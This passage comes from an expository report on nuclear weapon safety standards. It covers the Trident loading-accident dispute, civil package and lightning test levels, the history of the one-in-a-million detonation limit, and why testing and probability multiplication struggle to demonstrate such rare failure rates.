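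The change made it unnecessary to settle the dispute over the probability of a loading accident, because the weapon would no longer be present if one happened. This is often the easiest way to deal with an accident whose credibility is in doubt. It works only as long as crews follow the new procedure. In this case, it also did nothing about a propellant fire once the warheads were attached.

Researchers at Stanford examined whether to change the missile as well. They concluded in *Nuclear Weapons Safety and Trident* that no one could reliably calculate the probability of a serious accident, but they did estimate the consequences of one. *Notes on Trident Nuclear Weapons Safety* assumed that ten kilograms of plutonium escaped at the Kings Bay base in Georgia while the wind blew towards Jacksonville, 55 kilometres away. It estimated between 5 and 3,300 eventual deaths from cancer, depending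 on the weather and how quickly the particles settled.

According to the Stanford University News Service, John Harvey and Stefan Michalowski estimated that the possible modifications would cost between 1.8 and 5 billion dollars. A safer third-stage propellant would reduce a submarine's patrol area by 8 to 13 percent, but the Navy could recover all of that by removing one of the eight warheads from each missile. Arms reductions were likely to remove four anyway. Harvey and Michalowski (1994) later judged in *Nuclear weapons safety* that the effect on operations would be minor.

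The case for redesign nevertheless weakened. Later in the decade, the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* reported that retirements and new handling procedures had mostly resolved the panel's concerns, and that Drell himself no longer thought changes to the nuclear components justified the harm to reliability and arms control. The group campaigned on nuclear policy and was reporting his opinion second-hand, but its account fits what had happened since 1990. The panel was right that the 1983 judgement lacked evidence, but the Navy was able to remove the loading danger without first obtaining that evidence.

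### Deliberate acts and deliberate exposure

The credibility judgement is about accidents. American policy deals with deliberate acts under separate standards. A Department of Defense directive of 1984 required positive measures, meaning design features or procedures that exist mainly for nuclear safety, to do four things:

- prevent a weapon in an accident, or one that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear yield;
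- prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without authority;
- prevent anyone from doing so inadvertently, in all normal and credible abnormal environments;
- keep the weapon physically secure.

The word "credible" appears only in the standard on inadvertent acts. The Department of Defense's 1996 document separates the analysis of inadvertent launch from that of unauthorised launch. The inadvertent launch analysis covers human mistakes and failing parts, usually with fault trees. The unauthorised launch analysis covers weaknesses that a person could deliberately exploit, and is restricted to people who need to know.

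The separation is justified because past frequencies are a poor guide to attacks. Engineers can use records of lightning strikes to estimate the risk to a storage site, but an attacker can study the protections and choose the conditions they handle worst. In Sandia Corporation's 1961 report, the laboratories also noted that measures that work against mistakes, such as requiring two people to be present, may not work against a group that wants the weapon to detonate. The possibilities they considered included sabotage, mental illness, a crew acting on faulty information, and the seizure of weapons based with allied forces.

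Accidents and attacks are separated more by their causes than by their physical effects. A fire started by a saboteur is as hot as one started by a fuel leak, and the same protection applies to both. But an attacker may exceed the limits in the STS, so guards, locks and launch controls have to address that danger. A weapon that meets the accident limits may still be vulnerable to a determined person with access.

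The armed forces must also avoid creating accident conditions. The first rule in the Department of Defense's *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996) forbids intentionally exposing a nuclear weapon to an abnormal environment except in an emergency. Without this rule, a commander might reason that a weapon designed to withstand a fire could safely be stored next to one. The one-in-a-million limit is meant for unavoidable exposures. Other rules reduce the chances for accidents by minimizing movements and banning the use of real weapons for training.

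The emergency exception allows a crew to jettison a weapon if they follow the plans for the area. In the first recorded American accident, in February 1950, the crew of a failing B-36 flew out over the Pacific and dropped their weapon before bailing out. The 1996 rules would allow a crew to do the same today, so a fall from an aircraft has to stay on the list even though the crew would have dropped the weapon deliberately.

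## Setting and testing levels for fire, lightning, drops and crashes

An entry such as "aircraft fire" on the list of credible accidents is too general to test against. A test engineer also has to know how hot the fire is, how long it burns, and whether it surrounds the weapon or heats only one side. Sandia Laboratories' *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (1972) lists fire, crushing, severe shock, lightning, flooding and fragments as conditions that had recently entered the guidance for new weapons, and says they were hard to define precisely.

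The government classifies most of the levels it has set for weapons. Lightning is an exception, because researchers have published the levels they recommended for stockpile-to-target sequences (STS). For fires, drops and crashes, the American rules for packages that carry radioactive material are a complete public example.

### The civil package tests

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's package rules are in Part 71 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Incorporations by reference* (2015), a page of the government's online edition of the code, contains the tests in the text current in July 2026. Section 71.71 covers normal transport, 71.73 covers "hypothetical accident conditions", and 71.74 covers accidents involving plutonium shipped by air.

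| Hazard | Normal transport | Accident | Plutonium by air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop or impact | 0.3 to 1.2 m, depending on weight | 9 m | 129 m per second |
| Crush | At least five times the package's weight for 24 hours | 500 kg steel plate falling 9 m (some light packages only) | 31,800 kg pressing through a bar 5 cm wide |
| Puncture | 6 kg steel cylinder falling 1 m | 1 m drop onto a steel bar 15 cm across | 3 m fall against a steel probe, then two blows from a steel beam falling 46 m |
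| Heat | Air at 38°C, with sunshine | Fire of at least 800°C for 30 minutes | Aviation fuel fire for 60 minutes |
| Water | Rain at 5 cm an hour for an hour | 0.9 m deep for some fissile packages; 15 m for a separate, undamaged specimen | 0.9 m deep; pressure equal to about 400 m for a separate, undamaged specimen |

In both accident columns, the package goes through the tests from top to bottom so that damage accumulates, except in tests that use a separate specimen. In the normal tests, the tester may use a fresh specimen for each of the drop, compression and penetration tests after the water spray.

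Civil packages, like weapons, have separate requirements for normal and accident conditions. A package must contain its contents and, if they are fissile, prevent a chain reaction, while a weapon in an accident must avoid a nuclear detonation. The civil figures are therefore useful for describing accidents, but a package passing the civil tests is no evidence that a weapon would be safe.

The rules also differ in how much physical testing they require. eCFR's *Demonstration of compliance* allows an applicant to evaluate most packages with a full specimen, a scale model or another method, but it requires physical tests of packages used to send plutonium by air.

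### Fire

Engineers describe a fire by its temperature, duration and heat flux (the power arriving at each square metre of surface). In a large fuel fire, most of that heat arrives as radiation. The radiated flux is εσT⁴, where T is the absolute temperature, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power) and ε is the emissivity, the flame's output as a fraction of a perfect radiator's at the same temperature.

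A perfect radiator at 800°C (1,073 kelvin) emits about 75 kilowatts per square metre, roughly a hundred times the strongest sunshine in the normal transport test, averaged over its twelve hours. The accident rule requires the fire to have an average emissivity of at least 0.9 and, in calculations, the package surface to absorb at least 80 percent of the radiation reaching it. At those minimums, the surface initially absorbs about 54 kilowatts per square metre, plus whatever heat the hot gas adds by contact. The net flow falls as the surface heats up and radiates back.

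Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, a fire at 1,000°C radiates about twice as much as one at 800°C. A specification that gives only "a fuel fire for 30 minutes" could therefore describe two quite different tests. The plutonium rule is almost as loose, since it specifies the fuel and the size of the flames but no minimum temperature.

In the accident test, engineers support the package one metre above a pool of fuel that extends between one and three metres beyond it on every side. The air has to be calm enough for the flames to engulf the package. Engineers can use a furnace instead if it delivers the same total heat at an average of 800°C. After the heating ends, they may not cool the package artificially or put out any part that is still burning. This matters because heat keeps moving inwards after the flames have gone, and the middle of a large object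 can reach its highest temperature long after its surface has started to cool. VanSant, Carlson and colleagues (1993), at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, wrote guidelines for planning, running and reporting these tests.

The engulfing-fire test leaves out uneven heating. It is a reasonable choice when total heat is the main concern, as it is for a sealed container. But in an accident, wreckage can shield part of a weapon while fire heats the rest. If the weapon's safety depends on weak links failing before strong links, the order in which parts heat up matters as well as the total heat. A test that heats all sides evenly would not reveal a problem that appears only when one side heats first, so engineers also have to examine partial fires.

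It also leaves out solid rocket propellant. Spilled fuel needs air, which limits how fast and how hot it burns. Propellant contains its own oxidiser and can burn much hotter, and burning pieces may lie directly against a surface. For example, a perfect radiator at 2,000°C emits about 20 times as much heat as one at 800°C, so it would give off in 90 seconds what the cooler one gives off in half an hour.

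A 90-second propellant fire and a half-hour fuel fire that deliver the same total heat would do different damage. The propellant fire might melt the outside of a thick object while the inside stayed cold, whereas heat from the fuel fire would spread further in. An engineer therefore can't substitute the fuel fire for the propellant fire, and the specification for a weapon carried on a missile needs a separate entry for each.

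Some fire tests are run to learn how an item behaves, not to decide whether it passes. In the late 1960s Sandia's new safety department exposed ordinary components to fires and other accident conditions. Weaver recounts that the results shocked even the safety engineers, who collected the damaged parts in a "burned board room". There, managers and visiting defence officials could see that circuit boards, wires and switches had not failed in the ways everyone had assumed. A pass mark would have been of little use at that stage because nobody yet knew which behaviour to test for.

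### Lightning

The weapon specification for lightning goes back to *Recommended baseline direct-strike lightning environment for stockpile-to-target sequences*, which Fisher and Martin Uman of the University of Florida wrote in 1989 from a review of research up to the end of 1988. They treated a direct strike on the warhead, or on equipment associated with it, as a credible possibility. Two decades later, the Livermore laboratory paid for a revision, *Update Direct-Strike Lightning Environment for Stockpile-to-Target Sequence* (Uman, Rakov and colleagues, 2010). It gives separate figures for negative flashes and the less common positive flashes, which carry positive charge from the cloud to the ground.

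Three of the quantities matter most here. Peak current largely determines the magnetic forces on conductors. Charge transfer, the current added up over time, is a guide to how much metal the arc melts where it attaches. The action integral, ∫I²dt, is the squared current added up over time, and multiplying it by a conductor's resistance gives the heat released in the conductor.

| Quantity | 1989, all flashes: median / 1 percent | 2010, negative: median / 1 percent | 2010, positive: median / 1 percent |
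|---|---|---|---|
| Peak current of first stroke (thousand amperes) | 30 / 200 | 30 / 150 | 35 / 500 |
| Charge transfer (coulombs) | 15 / 350 | 20 / 200 | 80 / 700 |
| Action integral (ampere² seconds) | 50,000 / 3 million | 80,000 / 3 million | 700,000 / 60 million |

The 1989 document gives its peak current for return strokes in general. A "1 percent" value is exceeded by 1 percent of events, and the original specification warned that these values are not absolute extremes. A weapon designer who has to argue for odds of one in a million therefore cannot stop at a level that one flash in a hundred exceeds.

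The largest change is in the action integral for positive flashes, which is 20 times the old figure. A joint with a resistance of one thousandth of an ohm would release 3 kilojoules of heat at the old level and 60 at the new one. Designers also need to know how fast the current rises, because a fast-changing current induces voltages in nearby wiring. The 1 percent value is 400,000 amperes per microsecond, close to the highest rates measured by then, which were 411,000 in lightning triggered by researchers and 380,000 in a strike on an aircraft in flight.

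Some of the other extreme values rest on less evidence. Uman and colleagues fitted a log-normal curve (a bell curve for the logarithm of the quantity) to measurements from lightning towers and read the 1 percent values off it. For the charge in positive flashes, the curve gives 700 coulombs, but the largest measured value was 400. Measurements at towers in Japan have since shown transfers of 300 to 1,000 coulombs in winter storms, and one of more than 3,000. In an international standard, 300 coulombs counts as "severe". A designer could defend any of several values, depending on which storms the weapon is likely to be exposed to.

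The values also can't be combined. In a positive flash, the 1 percent levels for the long, steady current after the first stroke are 10,000 amperes for its size and one second for its duration. Together they would transfer 10,000 coulombs, about 14 times the 1 percent value for charge. Schafer had complained about the same mistake of combining extreme values in humidity tests.

Sandia tests objects with a lightning simulator that discharges banks of capacitors through them. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Lightning lab*, the simulator can produce one stroke of up to 200,000 amperes, a second of up to 100,000, and a continuing current of several hundred amperes for hundreds of milliseconds. The staff run 200 to 300 tests a year. Sandia's *Lightning Facility* describes tests of direct strikes, nearby strikes, and whether continuing current burns through a surface. In one series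 on steel waste drums, engineers ran 300 to 500 amperes until 350 coulombs had passed, which matches the 1989 level for charge.

The simulator's peak current of 200,000 amperes also matches the 1989 level but is well below the 500,000 amperes in the revision. Based on the table, roughly 0.3 percent of negative first strokes and 6 percent of positive ones exceed the simulator's peak, if peak currents follow the log-normal curves exactly. For these stronger strokes, engineers have to extrapolate from smaller currents or rely on calculation. A natural flash can also contain many more than two strokes, with a 1 percent value of 25 for negative flashes.

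A weapon's specification also has to cover lightning strikes that miss the weapon, because their indirect effects are easier to overlook. After an explosion killed 12 miners at the Sago mine in West Virginia in 2006, a Sandia team spent ten days at the mine studying whether lightning could have ignited methane in a sealed underground section. The team described a route that investigators had not considered, in which current from a strike on the surface creates electromagnetic fields that spread through the earth.

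The weapon documents did not keep up with this research consistently. While working on the STS for the W80-4, a cruise missile warhead, engineers noticed that the latest lightning requirements differed from weapon to weapon and that nobody could trace them to a scientific analysis. Kaye proposed a common set, reasoning that lightning does not depend on which weapon it strikes. He added a polarity requirement, which led to electromagnetic field gradients beyond the limits in the military standard then in force.

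### Drops and crashes

The result of a drop test depends on the object's speed on landing, the hardness of the surface, the angle of impact and what lands on the object afterwards.

In the civil accident test, a package falls 9 metres. Ignoring air resistance, it lands at about 13 metres per second, or 30 miles an hour, with 88 joules of energy per kilogram. The two-inch drop that illustrates a weapon's normal environment produces half a joule per kilogram, so the accident drop has 177 times the energy per kilogram. The civil drop for normal handling is also higher than two inches. For packages under 5,000 kilograms it is 1.2 metres, which produces about 24 times the energy per kilogram.

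The rule specifies a 30-mile-an-hour impact onto a flat, "essentially unyielding" surface, so the package has to absorb nearly all the energy itself. If it crumples by 10 centimetres, its average deceleration is 90 times gravity. If soft ground gives way and the package stops over 50 centimetres, the average is 18 times gravity. A package that survives the test might therefore survive a much faster crash into soil, so the test speed can't be compared directly with the speed of a real crash. The unyielding surface also makes the test repeatable, because it is easier for two laboratories to build similar steel and concrete pads than to find identical soil.

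The tester has to drop the package in the position expected to do the most damage. A flat landing loads the whole structure, while a corner landing concentrates the force at one point. Engineers can use calculations or scale models to predict which position is worst, but if they choose wrongly, the package passes a milder test than the rule requires.

Crushing is a separate hazard for light packages because they gain little energy from their own fall. A 100-kilogram package dropped from 9 metres lands with about 9 kilojoules of energy, while the 500-kilogram plate in the crush test hits it with 44. In a road or rail accident, heavier freight could damage such a package more than the fall would. The rule limits the crush test to packages that weigh up to 500 kilograms, are no denser than water and have highly radioactive contents, though the last condition does not apply to packages carrying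 fissile material.

In the puncture test that follows, the package falls one metre onto the end of an upright steel bar. It has only a ninth of the energy it had in the main drop, but the test is severe because the impact is concentrated on a small area, which the earlier impacts may already have weakened.

Tests for aircraft crashes need higher levels. International package rules originally set the same tests for every means of transport. IAEA (1993), a document from the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposed special provisions for large quantities of radioactive material sent by air, because aircraft crashes damage packages more than other transport accidents do.

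The American plutonium rule starts with an impact at 129 metres per second, about 290 miles an hour, at a right angle to an unyielding surface. The energy per kilogram is 94 times that of the 9-metre drop. An object would have to fall about 850 metres without air resistance to reach this speed, so engineers need another way to accelerate it, such as a rocket sled. Testers choose the orientation they expect to cause the most damage by the end of the whole sequence, so they have to consider the later fire as well as the impact. The later blows from the probe and the falling steel beam presumably represent wreckage.

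Congress set a stricter requirement for foreign plutonium shipments that pass through American airspace. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff paper, a package must pass a drop test and then either the actual crash of a cargo aircraft fully loaded with such packages or other tests. The NRC must determine, after consulting independent scientists, that those other tests subject the package to greater stresses than a worst-case accident would.

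To define the worst case, the Livermore laboratory examined severe crashes, including the 1987 crash of a passenger jet, PSA Flight 1771, in California. The draft criteria used the worst accident in 38 years of worldwide records. This method is clear and checkable, but the level it sets depends on which years are searched.

Some real crashes don't fit either civil test. At a shallow angle, only part of the speed drives the object into the surface. At 30 degrees, that part is half the total speed and accounts for a quarter of the kinetic energy. A perpendicular test is more severe in this respect, but it can't reproduce the tearing and tumbling of a long slide. It also doesn't represent the gentler of the two falls at Goldsboro.

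### Immersion, fragments and stray power

Engineers describe immersion by pressure, duration and type of water. The 15-metre civil test applies 150 kilopascals and the plutonium test at least 4 megapascals, but both use undamaged specimens. A package damaged in the main sequence has to withstand only 0.9 metres of water, and none of these tests sets a duration. An STS entry based on the civil tests would therefore omit the damage and corrosion in a case like the bomb lost off Palomares.

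The useful quantities for specifying fragment and bullet impacts are mass, speed, shape, hardness and angle of impact. Energy alone is a poor substitute, because a blunt object and a sharp one with the same energy make different holes. The civil accident tests do not include a bullet impact, and the steel beam in the plutonium test lands end-on at about 30 metres per second, far slower than a bullet.

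Stray electrical power is less suited to a standard test. An engineer can specify a voltage, a current, a frequency and a duration, but the power that reaches a particular part depends on which wires the accident has cut, melted or pushed together. The civil rules don't mention it, because a container of radioactive material has no electrical function to trigger. Sandia Laboratories' 1972 paper observed that a weapon's safety is hard to predict when its response is hard to predict, and suggested making safety depend on less of the system. Engineers would then have fewer combinations of damage to analyse.

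### Order and combinations

Civil accident tests are done in the order drop, crush, puncture, fire and water. This order makes sense for a crash, in which impact tears off insulation or opens a gap, letting the fire reach further inside. eCFR also applies the drop, crush, puncture and fire tests in sequence to fissile packages sent by air, and requires that the contents stay incapable of a chain reaction.

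The rule requires the four tests in only one of their 24 possible orders. In an accident, fire can come first and weaken a structure that then falls or collapses. The hazards can also occur at the same time. Steel loses strength when hot, so a part that survives crushing while cold, and then a fire with no load on it, might still fail if wreckage presses on it during the fire.

The civil accident rule requires the tester to use the least favourable air temperature between −29 and 38°C for the feature under examination. This would partly cover an accident like the one at Bunker Hill, but the least favourable temperature may differ between features. Cold can make a metal case more brittle in the drop, while a warm start leaves the contents closer to their limit in the fire. A careful test programme may therefore need several specimens, starting at different temperatures.

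For weapons, Donnell recommends assuming that fire, crushing, shock and unintended electrical energy occur together, and possibly one after another in the worst order. This requirement is much stricter than the civil one, and no laboratory could test it literally. It is more useful as an instruction to designers, who can look for protection that does not depend on the order of events.

### Using tests to check computer models

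Donnell argues that testing alone can't establish a weapon's safety, because tests to the specified accident levels destroy expensive hardware, the facilities for some of them don't exist, and no number of them would cover the uncertainty about what accidents will be like. Existing facilities can also become unavailable or lose capabilities. *The Sandia Lightning Simulator* (2005) reported that the simulator had just returned to service after a decade of inactivity. In 1982 it sent 80,000 amperes through a whole F-14 fighter, from the nose to a wingtip. The laboratory can no longer repeat that test because it has since extended the building over the place where the aircraft stood.

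Engineers use most of their tests to find out how far they can trust a computer model. They build the model from known physics, use it to predict the result of an experiment, run the experiment and compare the result with the prediction. If they then adjust the model to fit the result, they have calibrated it. To validate it, they need another experiment whose data they did not use in the adjustment, preferably one close to the conditions they care about.

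Sandia's work on reinforced concrete is an example of the procedure. Researchers built sections of wall and sent currents of 30,000 to 200,000 amperes through them. They also tested the steel lattice without the concrete so they could measure the current at several points inside it, and compared the measurements with their electromagnetic models' predictions. They planned to use the models to calculate the forces on the wires that bond a building's lightning protection together, while high-speed cameras recorded how far the wires moved. The laboratory's account doesn't give the difference between the predictions and the measurements, which an outsider would need to judge the models.

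In another study, in the summer of 1991, engineers used rockets to trigger lightning from natural thunderstorms at a test structure. They measured the electromagnetic fields inside the structure and compared them with fields calculated by a computer code. Once satisfied with the agreement, they used the code to set upper bounds on the fields inside the structure during a severe flash, because they could not expect to capture such a flash in one summer.

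The code was linear, so doubling the current doubled the predicted field. This made it easy to scale up from the measured flashes, but the scaling fails if a larger current starts an arc across a gap that the smaller one could not jump. Good agreement with measurements at ordinary currents is therefore weaker evidence that the code is accurate at extreme ones.

Errors also grow as they pass through a calculation. If a fire model predicts a flame temperature of 1,073 kelvin and the true value is 5 percent higher, the radiated heat is about 22 percent higher than predicted, because it varies with the fourth power of temperature. For lightning, a current that is 10 percent too low gives an action integral about 19 percent too low, because the integral varies with the square of the current. An engineer who knows the size of the error can add a margin for it, but only over the range that the experiments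 covered.

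## The one-in-a-million limit and what evidence can show

A fire or impact test shows how a few specimens behaved in a few conditions. The limit for abnormal environments is one in a million, so engineers have to use a small number of results to support a claim about events too rare to observe. The officials who chose the limit did not settle how to show that a weapon meets it.

### From natural disasters to a limit per weapon

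In 1955 the Army's Office of Special Weapons Development tried to work out how many accidental nuclear detonations the country could accept. Its analysts took the major American catastrophes of the previous fifty years and used the deaths and damage from each to give it an equivalent nuclear yield. They then plotted frequency against yield, and reasoned that a country that had survived these disasters could survive accidental detonations at a similar rate. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) reproduced the results. For peacetime, the Army proposed about a tenth of the natural rate:

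| Yield of the weapon | Acceptable accidental detonations per year |
|---|---|
| Above 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | 1 in 3,300 |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 1 in 500 |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 1 in 125 |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 1 in 20 |

A megaton is a thousand kilotons. Added together, these rates would allow an accidental detonation about once every 17 years, usually of one of the smallest weapons.

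Martin Hellman of Stanford University reconstructed the method in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. He points out that the acceptable rate rises by a factor of about 4.6 from each row to the next. The area that an explosion devastates grows as the two-thirds power of its yield, so a tenfold change in yield changes the area by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. He also worked backwards from about 500 American deaths a year in natural disasters and found that the top row implied 50 million deaths from a single detonation, which he took as a possible sign of sloppy work. His calculation seems to overlook the tenfold reduction for peacetime, which would bring the figure down to 5 million. The top row is also doubtful because fifty years of records can't establish the rate of something that happens once in 10,000 years, so the analysts must have extended their curve far beyond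 the data.

The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project had its own doubts about comparing nuclear accidents with natural disasters. It expected people to accept an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, but to blame a nuclear accident on the "irresponsible" military and scientists. Someone might also mistake an accidental detonation for an attack and retaliate, a danger that hurricanes do not pose. The project still used the figures because it could find no other study that offered a logical basis for a limit.

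To get a limit for each weapon, the Project multiplied the acceptable yearly rate by the number of years a weapon would spend in the stockpile, and divided by the number of weapons. For 2,000 weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons, each kept for ten years, the limit would be 0.008 × 10 / 2,000, or four in 100,000 per weapon. The Project also calculated the chance of getting through the period without any detonation. For the smallest weapons, this was about 60 percent, which it considered too low. For weapons in storage, apart from the smallest, it settled on a limit of one in 10 million over a weapon's life.

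### The missing unit

The Project had also surveyed the safety requirements for weapons proposed or approved in 1956 and early 1957, and found that they differed in both the numbers and the conditions to which the numbers applied. The confusion lasted another decade. Stevens gives a typical requirement from the 1960s, which set a limit of one in a million during storage, transport and handling. It did not specify whether the limit applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, or to a year or a lifetime. According to Weaver, some agencies calculated the chance of a detonation assuming that an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident.

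Carl Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission on the Defense Department's behalf. He worried that critics might read the requirement as allowing each weapon a one-in-a-million chance of detonating. With 10,000 weapons, the national risk would then be about one in 100, which no one in authority could accept. Sandia's engineers told him that they had meant one in a million for a single weapon in a single accident. Walske suggested separate limits for accidents and everyday service, and the discussions led to one in a million for accidents and one in a billion for everyday service. Across 10,000 weapons, the everyday limit gave a national risk of one in 100,000, which seemed tolerable. Walske issued the standards on 14 March 1968.

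The everyday limit therefore came from a judgement about acceptable national risk, and Walske's total left out accidents. The American record contains 32 accidents. If each involved one weapon that only just met the one-in-a-million limit, together they would add a risk of about three in 100,000, three times the total he had found tolerable.

The units were also still not quite clear, because the letter set the abnormal limit "per warhead exposure or accident". If a bomber carrying four weapons crashes, a limit per weapon would allow a chance of nearly four in a million that at least one detonates, but a limit per accident would allow only one in a million.

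Walske told the Commission he understood from informal discussions that the standards would not add to development time or costs. This was optimistic, as Sandia's new safety department soon concluded that existing methods could hardly measure such probabilities, even with the clearer wording.

### Why the limit assumes the accident

The overall chance of a detonation in an accident is the product of two probabilities:

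P(detonation) = P(accident) × P(detonation | accident)

The vertical bar means "given". The abnormal limit applies only to the last term. Suppose a weapon had one chance in 1,000 of being caught in a fire during its life, and one chance in 1,000 of detonating in that fire. An agency that multiplied the two would get one in a million and pass the weapon, even though its chance of detonating in a fire is 1,000 times Walske's limit.

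A conditional limit suits designers, who can change how a weapon responds to a fire but not how often bombers crash.

However, a conditional probability has no definite value until someone defines the condition. "A truck accident" could mean a scraped bumper or a burning fuel tanker. Suppose that one truck accident in 1,000 causes a severe fire, and that a weapon has a one in 10,000 chance of detonating in a severe fire and no chance otherwise. Averaged over all truck accidents, the chance of detonation is one in 10 million, which is within the limit. Given a severe fire, the chance is 100 times the limit. An analyst could therefore make a weapon look safer by adding harmless accidents to the definition. To avoid this, analysts have to apply the limit separately to each severe condition in the stockpile-to-target sequence.

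Even a precise definition of an abnormal environment leaves some things to chance, such as which side of the weapon the fire heats first and how the wreckage lands. The engineers may also be wrong about the design. If they think there is one chance in 1,000 that every weapon of a type shares a dangerous flaw, they expect either no trouble or trouble in fire after fire. A single probability can hide the difference between this situation and one in which about one fire in 1,000 ends badly.

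### What a run of successes can show

Suppose engineers run *n* independent trials of a device that fails with probability *p* each time. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect run, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the 95 percent upper bound because, if the true failure rate were any higher, a run of that length with no failures would happen less than one time in 20.

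Engineers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a device fails at most once in 1,000 trials. They need about three million to show a rate of at most one in a million, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. For the limit of one in a billion for normal environments, they would need three billion trials, each covering a full weapon lifetime.

Sandia's lightning laboratory runs up to 300 tests a year. At that rate, 3,000 tests would take ten years and three million would take 10,000 years. Wolfgang calls a probability of one in a million almost impossible to verify, because the tests would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than anyone would ever make for the weapons. Even that many tests would be too few for 95 percent confidence, since 100,000 tests without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 33,000.

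The accident record is far smaller. With 32 accidents and no nuclear detonation, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/32), or about 9 percent per accident, some 90,000 times the limit. The calculation also treats the accidents as 32 comparable trials, but in several of the early ones the nuclear material was not in the weapon, so a nuclear detonation was impossible. If only half of the accidents were relevant, the bound would rise to 17 percent.

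A simple count also leaves out how close each accident came to disaster. Goldsboro, where a single switch prevented a detonation, counts as one success, the same as an accident that barely affected the weapon. Weaver quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who compared the space shuttle's record before the Challenger disaster to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Engineers can learn more from examining the wreckage than from counting accidents.

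Some analysts prefer Bayesian methods, which start from a judgement and adjust it as evidence comes in. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of a detonation per accident is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in a million. After 32 comparable accidents without a detonation, her confidence in the smaller figure should rise only from 50 percent to 50.8 percent, so her conclusion still depends almost entirely on her initial judgement.

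Engineers learn more from each test if they increase the load until the part fails, instead of only recording whether it passed. From a few dozen results they can estimate the average strength and how much it varies. If strengths follow a bell curve, a part has a one in a million chance of failing when the specified load is about 4.75 standard deviations below the average strength. But a few dozen results can't show whether the bell curve holds that far from the average. A rare manufacturing defect could produce much weaker parts that never appeared in the sample.

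### Multiplying two protections

Since nobody can run enough tests to show that a single device would fail only once in a million accidents, designers put several in series, so that all of them have to fail before a detonation is possible. If each of two devices fails once in 1,000 accidents, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Engineers could then support that figure with about 6,000 tests, 3,000 of each device, instead of three million tests of one. A third device at the same level would bring the chance down to one in a billion. In a simplified example that uses these numbers, Wolfgang has three safety devices protecting the weapon in ordinary service. For an accident, he assumes that one has been destroyed and relies on the other two.

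The calculation is only valid if the failure of one device doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. The general rule is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails)

Suppose that in one accident in 10,000 a single blow disables both devices. The chance of losing both is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit, even though each device on its own fails less than once in 1,000 accidents. To stay within the limit, designers have to keep the combined chance of all such shared causes below one in a million. Showing this by testing would take three million trials of the pair.

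Multiplying the probabilities therefore saves a great deal of testing, but the claim then depends on the devices failing independently, which engineers mostly have to support by argument. They can point out, for example, that the devices use different materials and work on different principles, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Weaver warns that this argument becomes harder to make as the design becomes more complex.

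Multiplying the failure rates can also give the wrong answer when accidents vary in severity, even if the devices have no flaw. Suppose one fire in 1,000 is hot enough to destroy both devices, and neither ever fails in a milder fire. Each device then fails in one fire in 1,000, but they always fail together, so the chance of both failing is also one in 1,000. Someone who tested the devices separately in a random selection of fires would get the right failure rate for each, but multiplying the rates would give one in a million. The multiplication has to be valid within each specified level of severity, which is another reason to define the accident carefully.

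### Judgement and human conduct

Some of the strongest doubts about these numbers came from inside the laboratories. Stevens, who ran Sandia's new safety department, was frustrated by fault trees with overall probabilities of one in ten billion or smaller, which nobody could have had the data to support. His staff also tried a computer program on the wiring of an imaginary electric stove, which had switching functions similar to an early weapon's but didn't require secrecy. The wiring had far too many possible failure paths to analyse, even on Sandia's fastest scientific computer.

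Although the laboratories had a numerical requirement, Stevens and a colleague at Sandia's Livermore site agreed around 1970 not to assign probabilities in their nuclear safety analyses. Stevens wanted his engineers to put the safety hardware on a table, state how it would behave in an accident and invite sceptics to prove them wrong. They still used fault trees to show a system's logic and check whether a safety argument was feasible.

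Elise Rowan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, set out an outsider's objections in a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015). Analysts may leave out a scenario, have too little data or miss a connection between two failures. They also have to use judgement throughout, and the organisations that build and operate American weapons also assess them. Outside experts review some of the work, but most of the details are secret, so the public can't check how much of a given figure comes from tests and how much from opinion.

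Her main concern is human conduct, which analysts of other complex systems, such as nuclear power and civil aviation, believe contributes to 70 to 90 percent of accidents. She cites a published analysis of a naval procedure that gives a one-in-a-million chance of an operator pressing a power button too early. The only reason stated for that number is that the operator was well trained. Supporting it for a switch would take three million trials, and it is hard to see how anyone could know it for a human operator.

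The 1968 letter covered detonations "due to" component malfunctions, not human error. In 1957, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project had assumed that human error would cause about ten times as many accidental detonations as component failures would, though it admitted that this was partly an educated guess. If the guess was roughly right, a weapon that exactly met a limit for component failures alone would have a total risk about eleven times that limit.

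When Rowan put the question to Sandia, the laboratory's specialists replied that the calculations include the chance of human error in the laboratories' own part of the work, such as manufacture, assembly, testing and inspection. They added that the limit assumes the accident has already happened, so it makes no difference whether a pilot's mistake or a broken engine caused the crash.

The second point is correct about the cause of the accident, but people can also change the state of a weapon before an accident. On older bombs, a crew member could operate the main safety switch by bumping the control, or by playing with it out of boredom. A crash would then have been much more dangerous than with the switch at "safe". Human conduct can therefore affect the chance of a detonation given an accident, which is the quantity that Walske limited. Rowan concluded that the calculations may not include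 this kind of error once a weapon is in military hands. The military's separate launch analyses do consider human error, but she found no public description of the standards used to judge their results.

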